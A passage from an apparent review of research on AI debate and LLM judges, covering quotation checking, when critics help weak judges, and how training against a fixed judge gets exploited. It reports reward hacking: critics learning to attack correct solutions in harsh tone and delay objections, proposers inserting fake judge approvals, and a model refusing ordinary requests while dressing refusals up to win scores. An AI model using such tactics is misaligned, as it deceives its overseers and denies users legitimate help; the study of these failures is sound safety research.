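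To measure what the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues also ran versions in which the model judge saw only quotations or only arguments. In both debate and consultancy, it was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. The debaters' own words lowered the judge's accuracy because they helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. The researchers kept both in their main experiments because people find quotations without arguments unnatural to read. The quotation-only transcripts were probably shorter, which could explain part of their advantage.

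Selecting more persuasive arguments raised the judge's accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy. The more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations. This may be why persuasion and accuracy rose together in debate, since debaters have a reason to look for real evidence when the judge rewards it.

These results come from 2023 models, and a current model could easily read a 7,000-token story itself. They remain relevant for sources that a judge can't read in full, but Khan and colleagues doubted whether the method would carry over to questions that need a much larger body of evidence, such as a scientific literature.

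### The judge still preferred longer arguments

The model judge still preferred longer arguments when quotations were verified. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated 291 questions, with instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. The debaters' Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses, rose with the word count.

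Khan and colleagues attribute the rise to verbosity bias, but longer arguments can also hold more quotations, so some of it may reflect better evidence. They had faced the same difficulty when a second model criticised each draft and the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the criticism or the added length was responsible.

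To remedy this, they set a strict word limit, asking each debater for 100 words and discarding arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for every argument they needed, because models often miss a word target, and truncated long ones if too few met the limit. This narrowed the differences in length but didn't reduce the judge's bias. In the logistic model introduced earlier, with the length bias b set to 1, a 150-word argument would still beat an equally good 70-word one 68% of the time.

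People seem to have been less sensitive to length in these debates. In an earlier round of the study, Khan and colleagues gave human judges some debates with 80 to 110 words per argument and others with 300 to 350. People judged between 86% and 92% of debates correctly in this round and in every other round that used GPT-4 models as debaters. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. Nine found longer arguments easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Judges who look mainly for quotations may skim the extra text in longer arguments.

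### Less benefit when nothing is hidden

A quotation gives the judge a fact it could not otherwise have, but if the judge already has all the material, the debaters can only help it reason. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested how much this difference matters on nine tasks of 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters.

Three of the tasks used articles that the judge could not see, with a tool to verify quotations. Debate helped most judges on these tasks, but every judge did even better when it read the article itself. In five text tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these, debate gave only one of the four judge models, GPT-3.5, a statistically significant advantage over answering alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which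 was judging copies of itself, both did worse after reading a debate.

Khan and colleagues also found little benefit when GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself. Debate beat ordinary ways of answering on only one of ten standard benchmarks. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from GPT-4's arguments either.

Kenton and colleagues found that when a model chose a wrong answer to argue for, the judge was much more likely to reject it if an opponent argued against it than if the model argued alone. The judge also rejected somewhat more right answers when there was an opponent.

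### A critic whose objections the judge can test

Elasky and colleagues looked for when debate helps a judge that can see everything. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The critic first stated whether it agreed with the proposer's solution and why, and two more rounds of argument followed. They compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

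They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In terms of the four cells of the table in the first section, it is the average of two scores:

$$F_{\text{correct}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + FP + FN}$$

The lenient judge in that table has an F1 of 0.88 on correct answers but 0.29 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.58. The stricter judge, which accepted 64 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, has the same accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.74.

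Debate improved the judge's score in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater / judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
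| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The last two results could be due to chance, but the experiment could have missed a true gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

In the three successful pairings, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 points, and wrongful rejections changed little. The critic's first message accounted for nearly all the benefit. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant made no clear difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points, so the benefit came from independent criticism more than from extra text.

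*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is a later account of the work. A commenter on it objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because a critic makes the judge's verdicts more evenly split between yes and no. The researchers responded by calculating the score of a judge that accepted solutions at random, at the same rate as the larger Qwen judge in each format. It would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of about 1 point, while the actual gap was 14 points.

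#### The critic has to be the better classifier

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the solution. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better, and the judge's score in debate came within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or ahead by only 0.7 points, so following it could not have helped much.

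The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but debate still failed in two of the pairings, so that advantage is not enough to make debate work.

Elasky and colleagues tested this condition more directly by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model and keeping the same transcripts. The larger judge scored 0.80 from the solution alone, compared with 0.66 for the smaller one. Both scored between 0.83 and 0.84 when they read a debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the larger judge had less to gain from the critic.

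#### The judge has to check what the critic says

The second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's words as claims to verify. A judge that merely summarises them is treating them as testimony. To see which the judges did, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or working out the rule of a puzzle. The table shows how often it had, among verdicts that turned out to be correct:

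| Judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge checked less when a critic was present, by 51 percentage points for gpt-oss-20B and 14 for Qwen3-4B. Each percentage comes from 51 to 89 transcripts, but a 51-point drop is too large for sampling error to explain. Nobody compared Claude's labels with a person's.

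Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the study does not show whether debate would fail if only one were missing. The judges that check more are also generally more capable.

### One failing input against pages of argument

A programming problem from the study shows what a useful objection looks like. The task is to build a tree, a set of nodes branching down from a single root, with a given number of nodes and a given total. The total is the sum, over all nodes, of the number of nodes in the branch starting at that node, including the node itself. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

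The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes. The judge read the program without a critic, traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted it. The program passed only four of ten hidden tests.

The critic objected that the program's lower limit was too low. A three-node tree has only two possible shapes. If both other nodes are children of the root, the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If they form a chain, it is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A total of 4 is therefore impossible, but the program prints "Yes" and builds the tree whose total is 5. Given this objection, the judge worked through a three-node case itself and rejected the program.

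A correct program has to work on every valid input, and the proposer's program fails on one small enough to check by hand. The judge can reject it without understanding the rest of the program or reading the rest of the defence, even if the proposer had written pages of true statements about how the program allocates nodes to levels.

A correct program has no equally short proof that it works, because a program that passes one test could still fail others. Short checks are therefore better at exposing wrong answers than at confirming right ones. This fits the fall in wrongly accepted solutions, but not every judge followed the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject too many correct programs when judging from the solution alone, and the critic's opening message mostly helped it accept more of them.

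#### When the judge doesn't run the check

A decisive counterexample doesn't help if the judge ignores it. In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that gpt-oss-120B's program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test cases that seemed to settle the matter, but the row for 0 falsely stated that the program had a special rule for that input. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

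Critics can also invent failures. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, and got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Critics wrongly objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, compared with less than 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues think the rate is higher in programming debates because a false trace looks plausible to a reader who is not running the program, whereas each puzzle comes with several worked examples that would expose a false rule.

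Even judges that check their verdicts may rely heavily on the critic. In their later account, Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall as a judge, the share of relevant cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But the researchers suspect that judges are mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts and a judge can check a claim badly.

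The same account also reports results on competition mathematics for three of the pairings. Debate beat consultancy for two of them, including gpt-oss, but consultancy was a poor baseline because the proposer's extra defence of its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points in all three. For gpt-oss-20B, debate only made up for this loss, scoring 0.746 compared with 0.750 when the judge saw the solution alone. Only Qwen3.5-35B scored higher with debate than with the solution alone, by about 5 points.

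### Telling the judge to verify

If judges don't check enough, an obvious remedy is to tell them to. Elasky and colleagues' standard prompt already did so. It required the judge to trace an example through the program, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, and to reject a program only with a specific input on which it fails. A fourth instruction told the judge to lean towards accepting the program when in doubt. The researchers then removed all four instructions and judged the same transcripts again. The table gives the macro-F1 scores on the programming problems:

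| Judge | Format | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Consultancy | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Debate | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

The instructions did not help either Qwen judge in debate, and they made the smaller one considerably worse in consultancy. The gpt-oss judge did better with them. Part of this improvement may be unrelated to verification, because without the instructions the judge more often gave verdicts in a format the researchers' software could not read.

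Demanding proof may have encouraged the judge to invent it. In one debate, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, overruled them, claiming that a bug would corrupt a list, although the line just above the supposed bug prevented that. It then gave two different traces of the same example, both wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran the comparison because they had noticed several verdicts like this one.

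Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict is a milder way to encourage checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that this either made no significant difference to accuracy or reduced it. They suggest that a weak judge that works through the problem itself may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

There is less evidence for checklists. Elasky and colleagues propose that the judge briefly compare the proposer's account of the problem with the critic's, then name the check that would best distinguish them. They also suggest measuring whether the critic is better than the judge on a small set of problems with known answers before deciding to use debate. They did not test either suggestion, and none of these experiments compared debate judges with and without a checklist.

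Khan and colleagues' stricter prompt did work, probably because software had already done the checking and the judge only had to notice a label. But tracing a program takes skill that a weak judge may lack and that an instruction does not supply.

For code, the equivalent of quote matching would be to run the program on the critic's input and show the judge the result. This would have exposed both the special rule that gpt-oss-20B imagined and the bug that Qwen3.5-35B invented. Khan and colleagues expected other subjects to need similar tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

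Running a program helps a judge check it only if someone knows what the program should do. Elasky and colleagues found a case in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, where the instructions implied that a list of dates from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. An automated review flagged at least one problem with the instructions or tests in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. A critic that knew about such a flaw could truthfully report that a sound program fails its test.

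## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Most of the debaters in the last section had never trained against their judge. When debaters do train against it, even a small bias in the judge can determine many verdicts.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Most of the experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning that repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several arguments, often eight, for the same side of the same question.
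2. The judge reads each one, and its verdict becomes the reward.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make above-average arguments more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The judge usually stays fixed during training. The algorithm has no access to the right answer, so it reinforces any behavior that wins verdicts, whether that is pointing out a real error in the opponent's case or sounding confident.

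Suppose harsh critiques win 55% of the time and measured ones 50%, whatever the quality of the answer, and that a critic starts out harsh 5% of the time. In an idealised version of training, the odds of a harsh critique grow by the same factor at every step:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \, e^{\eta d t}$$

Here p is the share of critiques that are harsh, t is the number of steps, d is the advantage in win rate (0.05) and η is the speed of learning. With η = 1, half of the critiques are harsh after 59 steps and 95% after 118. The judge's bias stays at five points throughout. But because more critiques are harsh, the share of verdicts changed by harshness rises from about 1 in 400 at the start to about 1 in 21 after 118 steps. If the bias were one point, the critic would still reach 95% harsh critiques, but it would take 589 steps.

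The effect can also grow once nearly every critique is harsh. The algorithm is then comparing harsh critiques with harsher ones, so it pushes the model towards critiques harsher than any the judge was tested on.

Honest criticism spreads in the same way, and faster if it wins by more. But when the proposer's answer is correct, the critic has no fatal error to find and can win only if the judge makes a mistake. These debates become more common as the proposer improves. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the share of debates the critic deserves to win falls from 40% to 10%.

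### Which weaknesses training finds first

A judge can have many weaknesses, and a model does not learn to exploit them all at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems against judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. To predict which trick the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often it produced each trick before training by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. A trick that appears in 2% of outputs and fools the judge 60% of the time would therefore rank above one that appears in 1% and fools it 90% of the time.

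The prediction was right in all 12 main runs where the model exploited its judge. The trick that most often fooled the judge came first in only six of them.

Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to produce these tricks, because the original model hardly ever did. In runs without that fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Every argument, by contrast, has a length and a tone. If the same rule holds in debate, debaters should learn early in training to exploit a judge's bias towards length or tone, even if the judge has worse weaknesses that they rarely come across.

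In each of four further runs, the researchers added a rule to block one trick, and the model exploited another. A rule against long arguments could likewise lead debaters to look for a different weakness.

The model exploited its judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. In this training method, the algorithm also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If a fraction q of eight answers earns the reward, each rewarded answer gets a push of

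$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If a trick earns the only reward in its group of answers, training reinforces it with a weight of about 2.5. If five honest answers also earn the reward, the weight is only about 0.5. Developers would mainly use debate on hard questions, where honest answers succeed less often and training would therefore reinforce successful tricks more strongly.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a model with no opponent can learn to persuade a judge without getting more answers right. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and trained on its own verdicts about the answers. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, which a restrictive answer format kept low, stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so the model had learned to convince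 the judge without writing more.

### Critics that attack correct answers

In a debate, an opponent can expose a trick like this, but it may also learn tricks of its own. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a debate on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. Kenton and colleagues compare this work with their own 2026 experiments.

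In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic assessed it. In the four-turn version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded once more. The researchers also trained a proposer without a critic, using as the reward either the judge's verdicts, which they expected to work worst, or the correct answers, which they expected to work best.

Proposer accuracy on new questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended with accuracy between that of the two comparison runs, as the researchers expected. With the Qwen judge, all the runs ended with similar accuracy, probably because this judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start.

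But the judges' verdicts became less accurate. In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more of them, though the change was slower and smaller.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In the four-turn debates, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack the solution only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

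These critics persuaded the judge with their tone. They had little room to use length, because each piece of writing was limited to 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit, the critics' arguments grew long and won almost every time. Critics can therefore exploit several features of an argument, including length and tone, and a word limit restricts only length.

#### Why the critics learned this

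Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic earns its reward by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, so it has no incentive to admit that a solution is correct. The critic also speaks last. Both versions of the debate had these features, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Changing the speaking order would not fix the incentive, because a critic facing a correct solution would still gain only from a wrong verdict.

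Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, the critic saw many correct solutions and had little space to find the errors in the others, which would make unfounded attacks relatively more rewarding.

The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer without a critic. They also didn't test an untrained critic for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether training the critic helped the proposer.

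#### Whether the verdicts need to be accurate

Wells and colleagues ask whether falling judge accuracy matters if the proposals keep improving, since people will use only the proposals after training. The overcautious judge in the first section still favoured correct answers, accepting 40% of them and 10% of wrong ones.

This works only while the judge accepts enough answers. If the critic drives the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers down to 4% and 1%, correct answers still earn four times as much reward on average. But if the judge gives one verdict on each answer, at least 72% of groups of eight will contain no accepted answer. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing from it.

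Inaccurate verdicts also make it hard to tell when training has stopped working. Wells and colleagues could measure proposer accuracy because they had the right answers. Developers won't have the right answers for most of the tasks where they need debate, though they could occasionally check the judge on questions with known answers.

Self-play adds another risk. One model plays both roles, so the model people will later rely on for answers has also practiced making unfounded attacks. The experiment measured the model's performance in mathematics and does not show whether this practice would affect its honesty elsewhere.

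### Correcting the judge before training

Developers can try to remove a judge's biases before the debaters train against it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for debates about stories that the judge could not read. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, at first agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Michael (2024) says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

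Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge model on about 1,600 transcripts of debates and consultancies, each with a human judge's verdict and confidence. This made the model more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. They then froze the judge and trained versions of Llama 3 8B against it, some as debaters and some as consultants.

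The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters trained, but showed no clear trend as the consultants trained. Averaged over training, it was 77% for debate and 68% for consultancy. Most of this gap came from reading arguments for both sides. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's case.

By the end of training, the debaters were quoting almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less than before, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers then tested both with a second judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but the consultants' were much less so (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the judge they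 trained against.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the corrected judge contributed, because no debaters were trained against the original judge for comparison. The debates also used verified quotations, so a debater could win by finding better evidence. The debaters were small models even for 2024, and Arnesen and colleagues warned that stronger ones might still find arguments that confuse the judge.

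### Retraining the judge as the debaters change

A judge trained only once can fall behind as the debaters find new tactics. Experiments from August 2026 tested retraining the judge continually on the debaters' current behaviour, using a version of Irving and colleagues' image game in which a small classifier had to identify an image from 4 of its 36 cells.

In consultancy, one agent named a class, such as a digit, and chose all four cells. In debate, a critic chose two of the four cells to make the judge doubt that class. Each agent searched for the best moves against the current judge instead of learning them. This search imitates the end result of training.

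The researchers used quantilization to control how hard the agents optimised. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks one at random from the top k. If k is 1, it always takes the best option, and if k covers all the options, it picks any of them at random.

For example, suppose that ten of the 58,905 ways to choose 4 cells out of 36 would make the judge very confident in the wrong digit. An agent choosing at random would pick one of these 0.017% of the time. An agent choosing at random from the top 1% would do so about 1.7% of the time if all ten ranked that high, and an agent that always took the best option might do so every time.

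The frozen judge had trained only on randomly chosen cells. As the consultant optimised harder against it, the share of images for which the consultant named the right class fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the image set. In debate, the same measure ended between 4 points lower and 2 points higher than with random choices. With optimisation at full strength, it was 5 to 23 points higher in debate than in consultancy.

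That advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained the judge at every step on the cells that the agents were now choosing. The table shows how often the proposer or consultant named the right class when the judge could see its claim:

| Images | Consultancy | Best version of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Clothing, altered to be harder to classify | 75.5% | 76.2% |

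In this game, debate apparently helped mainly by protecting a judge that had not learned to expect selected evidence. The critic kept the consultant from making the rare choices that fooled the frozen judge. Retraining made the judge harder to fool with those choices, so the critic had little to add.

The agents could not make false statements or long arguments, so the result may not carry over to debates in words. Retraining the judge also required the true class of every image. Developers don't have the answers to the questions where they need debate, so they would have to retrain the judge on questions with known answers and hope that what it learned also applied to the rest. Michael expected debate to need a lot of human feedback, comparable to what developers already use to train models on human ratings.

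Retraining can also make matters worse if the judge learns the wrong task. In another version of the game, the judge learned only to say whether the proposer's claim was correct. Its training errors fell steadily, but in 10 of 13 setups the proposer's accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, possibly because such a judge can predict well just by expecting claims to be wrong. Judges of debates between a proposer and a critic usually answer this same yes-or-no question.

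### Judges that reason before they score

In the last section's experiments, asking an untrained judge to reason step by step did little to improve its accuracy. Reasoning could still make a judge harder to exploit during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests, such as writing tasks, without debate.

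One study used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to match its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, which they learned to do either from the reference judge's written reasoning or by trial and error. Other models were then trained to win high scores from the small judges, and the reference judge scored the results.

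| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge (maximum 100) | Reference judge's scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

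The two 4B judges agreed with the reference judge about equally often, but training against them led to very different results. Testing a judge on existing outputs may therefore reveal little about how well it will work in training. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed judge hacking but did not prevent it. Longer reasoning helped, and judges that learned to reason in only about 40 tokens were much easier to exploit than those that used about 1,000.

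Even the high scores in the last two rows were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that made the refusal look justified. This also fooled the reference judge, which still failed to detect the tactic after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

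The reasoning judges seem to have resisted simpler tricks, since the models' scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The tactic that eventually worked also fooled stronger judges. These models had no opponent that might have pointed out that the requests were harmless.

For questions with a definite answer, how the judge uses its reasoning affects how often it accepts wrong answers. Zhou told a judge to recompute each answer independently, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. It could solve 93% of the problems on its own, but seeing the proposed answer had influenced its calculation. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers.

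A judge that commits to its own answer first will accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets problems wrong. This gives little protection on problems the judge cannot solve. On programming problems, Zhou took the solution that a small judge rated highest out of 16 and compared how often the judge accepted it with how often it worked. When the judge committed to its own solution first, the gap grew from 59 to 64 percentage points, because most of the judge's solutions were wrong.

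### Using the most capable judge

Better judges are usually harder to exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against frozen judges of different sizes and measured how much of each judge's initial resistance to wrong answers disappeared. A loss of 0% means that the judge accepted no more wrong answers than before, and 100% means that it accepted them all. The smallest model caused a loss of 98% in a 1.5B Qwen judge, 82% in a 3B one and 37% in a 7B one. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that weakening their judge made models exploit it faster.

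A judge's size alone does not protect it from being misled. In Wang's experiment, an 8B Llama judge lost 67% of its resistance and a 7B OLMo judge lost 85%. In Zhou's experiment, wrong answers from a model trained against its own verdicts also fooled larger judges. A 14B judge accepted 77% of these answers, up from 57% of the wrong answers given before training. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer.

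Wells and colleagues suggest that AI companies may want to use their most capable models as judges, even if these are as strong as the debaters. A company training a new model doesn't have to handicap its judge as experimenters do. The suggestion relies on the view that the newest models are at least as well aligned as older ones. Wells and colleagues would fine-tune the judge on claims that people can decide, until it judged them at least as well as people do. Its reliability on harder claims would depend on how well that training generalised.

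A judge this strong may benefit less from a debate. When Wells and colleagues used the same model as judge and debater, debate had no clear advantage over training the proposer alone on the judge's verdicts. The critics' harsh attacks still swayed that judge, but more slowly. A judge built from the same model as the debaters may also share their blind spots, and people can't check for this directly on questions they can't answer themselves.

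## Limits and penalties on length

The most direct way to stop a debater from winning by length is to limit how much it can write. Kenton and colleagues ran the main test of this defence in their 2026 training experiments at Google DeepMind. When critiques had no length limit, critics won almost every debate. When critiques were limited to 150 words, debate training produced more accurate answers than training without a critic, although the critics still learned to bluff.

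### The experiment

One model, similar in ability to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

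Kenton and colleagues compared three protocols:

1. **Solution only.** The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
2. **Solution and critique.** A critic reads the solution and responds to it before the judge decides.
3. **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** The proposer also answers the critique.

The proposer's reward was the share of eight judge votes that it won. As an upper reference point, the researchers also trained a proposer on the true answers, which the other runs used only for measurement. Debaters could reason for as long as they liked before writing, but neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

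### What critics did without a limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, including those where the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy also collapsed. A proposer learns little when the judge rejects nearly every solution.

The researchers blame verbosity bias in the judge, and a separate test shows that the judge model, Flash Lite, has such a bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from true and false statements and padded some with authoritative-sounding clauses that had no content. From Flash Lite's verdicts, they estimated a bias of 1.32 in favour of the padded answers on the log-odds scale of the logistic model introduced earlier, which means a padded answer would beat an equally good terse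 one about 79% of the time.

However, a longer critique has room for more objections, so the preliminary runs don't show whether the critics won because the judge was swayed by length or because it couldn't deal with every objection. The critic also has the advantage of tailoring its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write one that will survive any attack.

### Penalising extra words

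Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and a debater that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The critic's reward was therefore

$$R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{v}{8} - \lambda \max(0,\; w - L)$$

Here v is the number of votes for the proposer, w is the length of the critique in words, L is the limit and λ is the penalty per extra word. A rebuttal earned v/8 minus the same kind of penalty. The proposer's original solution had no word limit.

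The researchers do not give a value for λ. If it were 0.005 and the limit were 100 words, a 160-word critique would lose 0.3. That is more than two of the eight votes would add, so the extra 60 words would raise the reward only if they won at least three more votes. Votes can add at most 1 to the reward, so with this penalty a critic could not gain by running more than 200 words over the limit.

The penalty matters because training can override a prompt. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training. It ended up behaving the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. A word limit only in the prompt might have had as little effect. Truncation would be harder to evade, but it can cut off an argument before its main point.

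### Accuracy with limited critiques

The table compares the highest accuracy that the proposers reached on held-out problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers:

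$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This share is imprecise because both differences are small and the figure for true answers comes from one run. If that run's accuracy were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be about 66%.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than what happened after the peak. In the solution-only runs, the judge's MCC and accuracy fell even as the reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held steady from about 40% of the way through training. Developers who lack the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps working if they train past the peak.

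#### How proposers fooled the judge without a critic

In the solution-only runs, the proposer learned to add comments posing as the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. Over the same runs, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was still to come and always went first, so it counted only the possible selections from the first seven letters and got 2⁷ = 128. It then invented remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the logic clean,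 and the actual judge accepted the answer.

The correct answer is 704. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places among them, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. Each choice of remaining letters therefore allows k + 2 orders, not one. A critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence.

Tricks like these can spread easily because the same comment works on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Consistent with this, rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from true answers did. The difference was larger when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems.

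#### A short critique that worked

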